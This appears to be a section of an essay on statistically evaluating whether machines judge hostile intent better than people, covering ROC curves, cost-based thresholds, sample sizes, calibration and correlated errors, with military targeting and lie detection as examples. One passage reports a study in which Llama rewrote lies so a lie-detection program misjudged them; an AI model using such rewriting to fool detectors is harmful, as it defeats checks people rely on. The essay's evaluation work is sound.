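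*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) treats "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" as the same kind of question as whether a mammogram shows cancer. In one of its illustrations, a threshold for suspecting cancer catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women. A more lenient threshold catches 95% and wrongly flags 50%. If half the women had cancer, switching to the lenient threshold would lower accuracy from 80% to 72.5% without any loss of skill, since d′ is about 1.7 at both thresholds.

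Conversely, in Markowitz and Levine's experiment, the language models' accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% whichever theory they used, even though their thresholds differed greatly.

### Comparing whole curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a judge's hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Researchers can draw one for software by trying different thresholds on its scores. For people, they can use confidence ratings, and a five-step scale gives four points on the curve. If one judge's curve is higher everywhere, that judge is better whatever the threshold.

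The area under the curve, or AUC, sums this up in one number, but it can mislead when two curves cross. Suppose Levine is right that about one liar in eight is transparent, and no honest person looks like one of them. People who accused only the transparent liars would catch 12.5% of all liars without accusing anybody honest. Lie-detection software with a d′ of 1.31 would catch only about 4% if it were limited to wrongly accusing one honest person in 1,000. The software still has a much larger AUC, 0.82 compared with 0.56, because it catches more liars at any false-alarm rate above about 0.75%. If a flag leads to an attack, though, rates below 0.75% may be the only ones an army should use.

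### What each mistake costs

To choose a threshold, an army has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Let M be the cost of missing an attacker and W the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless person. With hit rate H, false-alarm rate F and base rate p,

average cost per case = p × (1 − H) × M + (1 − p) × F × W

Swets and colleagues give a formula for the threshold that minimizes this cost. In the same notation, a judge should flag a case when its likelihood ratio is higher than

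((1 − p) / p) × (W / M)

The judge should require more evidence when attackers are rare or when a wrongful flag does a lot of harm. Even with a better algorithm, someone has to choose how much evidence to require. In a report on airport screening and watch lists, the research centre CREATE (2022) points out that the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

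Suppose that 10,000 travellers say they mean no harm, and 100 of them are attackers who are lying. A human judge has the usual rates for passive lie detection, 47% hits and 39% false alarms. A machine has 74.4% hits and 25.6% false alarms. (These are the average accuracy in Loconte and colleagues' review, on the assumption that software is equally accurate on lies and truths.)

The table counts one point for each harmless person flagged. If a flag leads to an attack on the flagged person, a missed attacker counts as five points, as though he went on to kill five people. If a flag leads to questioning, a missed attacker counts as 100 points, the same as 100 needless interviews. Both columns assume that acting on a flag always stops a real attacker.

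| Policy | Harmless people flagged | Attackers missed | Cost if a flag means an attack | Cost if a flag means a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 100 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Human judge | 3,861 | 53 | 4,126 | 9,161 |
| Machine | 2,534 | 26 | 2,662 | 5,094 |
| Flag everybody | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

The machine makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, so it beats the human judge however much weight each kind gets. About 2.9% of its flags are right, compared with 1.2% of the human's. But if each of its flags led to an attack, the attacks would kill more than 2,500 harmless people to stop 74 attackers, and attacking nobody would be far better.

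A stricter threshold would barely help. With these penalties, the formula sets the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 19.8. If the machine's scores follow two bell curves, it would then flag about 5 attackers and 17 harmless people, for a total penalty of 490 points, compared with 500 for attacking nobody.

When a flag only leads to a question, the machine is much more useful. Compared with questioning nobody, it halves the combined harm from missed attackers and needless interviews, while the human judge reduces that harm by only 8%. At its present threshold, the machine is worth using if missing an attacker is between 34 and 288 times as bad as a needless interview. Below 34, it would be better to question nobody, and above 288, to question everybody, much as airports scan every bag. For the human judge, the range is only 82 to 114.

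Questioning can be a serious burden, however. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a period when the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years. The council also advises against putting all the consequences of polygraph screening on one numerical scale, because well-informed people disagree about, for example, how much staff morale matters compared with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. That is a good objection to relying on a single total. It applies less to a range such as 34 to 288, because people with different values can each check whether their own ratio falls inside.

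The base rate can matter more than the quality of the judge. According to the National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, if 1% of employees are spies, a test with an AUC of 0.90 that catches 80% of them will wrongly flag about 21 people for each spy it catches. A very poor test, with an AUC of 0.60, will wrongly flag about 73. But if only 0.1% of employees are spies, even the good test will wrongly flag about 208 people for each spy it catches.

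### How many judgments are enough

A comparison needs far more judgments than most of the experiments on hidden weapons or surrender have collected. Suppose that people are right 54% of the time and a machine 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need this many independent judgments from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.06² ≈ 1,060

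*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator based on this kind of approximation.

Hit rates are harder to compare because only attackers count towards them. Distinguishing a 70% hit rate from an 80% one takes about 290 attackers for each judge. If one car in 100 is hostile, each judge would have to assess about 29,000 cars. This is a good reason to measure sensitivity in a test where half the cars are hostile.

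Very low error rates also take many trials to establish. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain a rule for surgeons whose patients have never had a particular complication. After n cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. To show that a machine wrongly flags fewer than one harmless driver in 1,000, researchers therefore need about 3,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. If there is one false alarm, they need about 4,700 runs.

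All these figures assume independent judgments. Twenty verdicts from one soldier are partly repetitions of the same habits, and a hundred verdicts on one scene mostly measure how hard that scene is. If each person or scene contributes m judgments, and those judgments have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is

total judgments / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 106 soldiers each judge the same ten scenes, they make 1,060 judgments. But if verdicts on the same scene have a correlation of 0.1, those judgments provide only about as much information as 92 independent ones. Recruiting more soldiers would hardly increase that number, but adding scenes would increase it a lot. Lie-detection researchers face the same problem, and *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* used more than 45,000 judgments to estimate separately how much judges, speakers and individual statements vary.

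Treating repeated measurements as independent makes results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To avoid this, the paper resamples whole questions, not their individual rewordings. Researchers testing judgments of intent should likewise resample whole people and whole scenes.

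Having people and machines judge the same cases can reduce the number needed to detect a difference between 54% and 60% accuracy. If their results were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong in about 49% of cases. If they tend to find the same cases hard, and they differ in this way in only 30% of cases, about 650 shared cases are enough.

### What the averages hide

An army that wants to set a threshold also needs to know whether the machine's probabilities are right. A judge is well calibrated if, among the people it rates as 20% likely to be hostile, about 20% are. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

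Calibration in a test may not carry over to the field. Suppose a machine is well calibrated on a test in which half the drivers are hostile, and it rates one driver as 90% likely to be hostile. The evidence against him has a likelihood ratio of 9. At a checkpoint where one driver in 100 is hostile, the same evidence makes the chance only about 8%, so anyone who trusted the 90% rating there would greatly overestimate the risk.

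Averages can also hide errors that fall mainly on one group. A machine that wrongly flags 5% of harmless drivers might flag 4% of most drivers but 14% of a minority who make up a tenth of the traffic. Researchers should therefore report hit and false-alarm rates for each group, and they need enough cases in each. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 harmless members of the minority would be flagged, they need about 3,000 error-free runs with such people. Even if the rates are equal across groups, a larger share of flags will be wrong in a group where attackers are rarer.

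An average also doesn't show how a machine performs against someone trying to fool it. In Pfründer and colleagues' rewriting experiment, the lie-detection program's accuracy on the selected statements fell from 100% to 48% after people rewrote them, and to 46% after Llama did. After Llama's changes, though, the program's scores still distinguished many lies from truths (AUC 0.77, compared with 0.59 after the human changes). Llama had mainly made lies look truthful, so a lower threshold for calling a statement a lie would have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it would have helped much less against the human changes.

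### Do they make the same mistakes?

A person can catch a machine's mistakes only if the two tend to be wrong about different cases. Researchers measure this with a statistic called error consistency, or κ. Two judges "agree" on a case if both are right or both are wrong, and

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a person is right 70% of the time and a machine 80%, and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of cases. If they actually agree on 81%, κ is (0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.5. A κ of zero means they agree only as often as they would by chance.

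*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that κ can't reach 1 when two judges differ in accuracy. In this example, it can't exceed 0.74. κ is also imprecise; in the paper's simulations, its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials.

People and machines seem to make partly different mistakes when recognizing objects. *LAION-C* (2025), a test for image-recognition models, reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45. We don't know whether the same is true of judging intent.

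Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. More accurate models, even from different companies, shared more errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Averaging three such models is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters, by the formula for repeated judgments, while averaging three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to averaging about 2.1.

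An army could reduce the overlap by choosing models that structure their text differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected groups of five models this way. By majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain was modest, and the tests used exam-style questions, not judgments of people.

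### What to report, and when parity is not enough

A study that claims a machine judges intent better than people should report:

- both ROC curves, with the hit and false-alarm rates at the thresholds that people and machine would actually use
- the expected base rate, the share of flags that would be right, and the range of cost ratios for which each judge is worth using
- the number of judges, scenes and judgments, with confidence intervals that allow for repetition
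- calibration at the expected base rate, and error rates for each group
- results against people trying to fool the machine
- how often the machine is wrong about the same cases as people, and as any other machine meant to check it

Even a convincing win over people may not justify using the machine. Acting on its flags does less harm than flagging nobody only if

share of flags that are right > W / (W + M)

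In the example, this requires about 17% of flags to be right if they lead to attacks, but only 2.9% of the machine's flags are. If flags lead to questioning, only about 1% need to be right, and both the machine and the human judge meet that requirement. Being better than people is not enough if the machine fails this test, or if another option, such as questioning everybody or waiting for more evidence, would do less harm.

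When flagging someone as a threat can get them killed, many people would reject a policy that kills many harmless people to save slightly more. An army that accepts this objection should set a maximum false-alarm rate before testing, however badly its soldiers perform. It should also limit the total number of wrongful attacks, because a machine may judge many more people than soldiers would.
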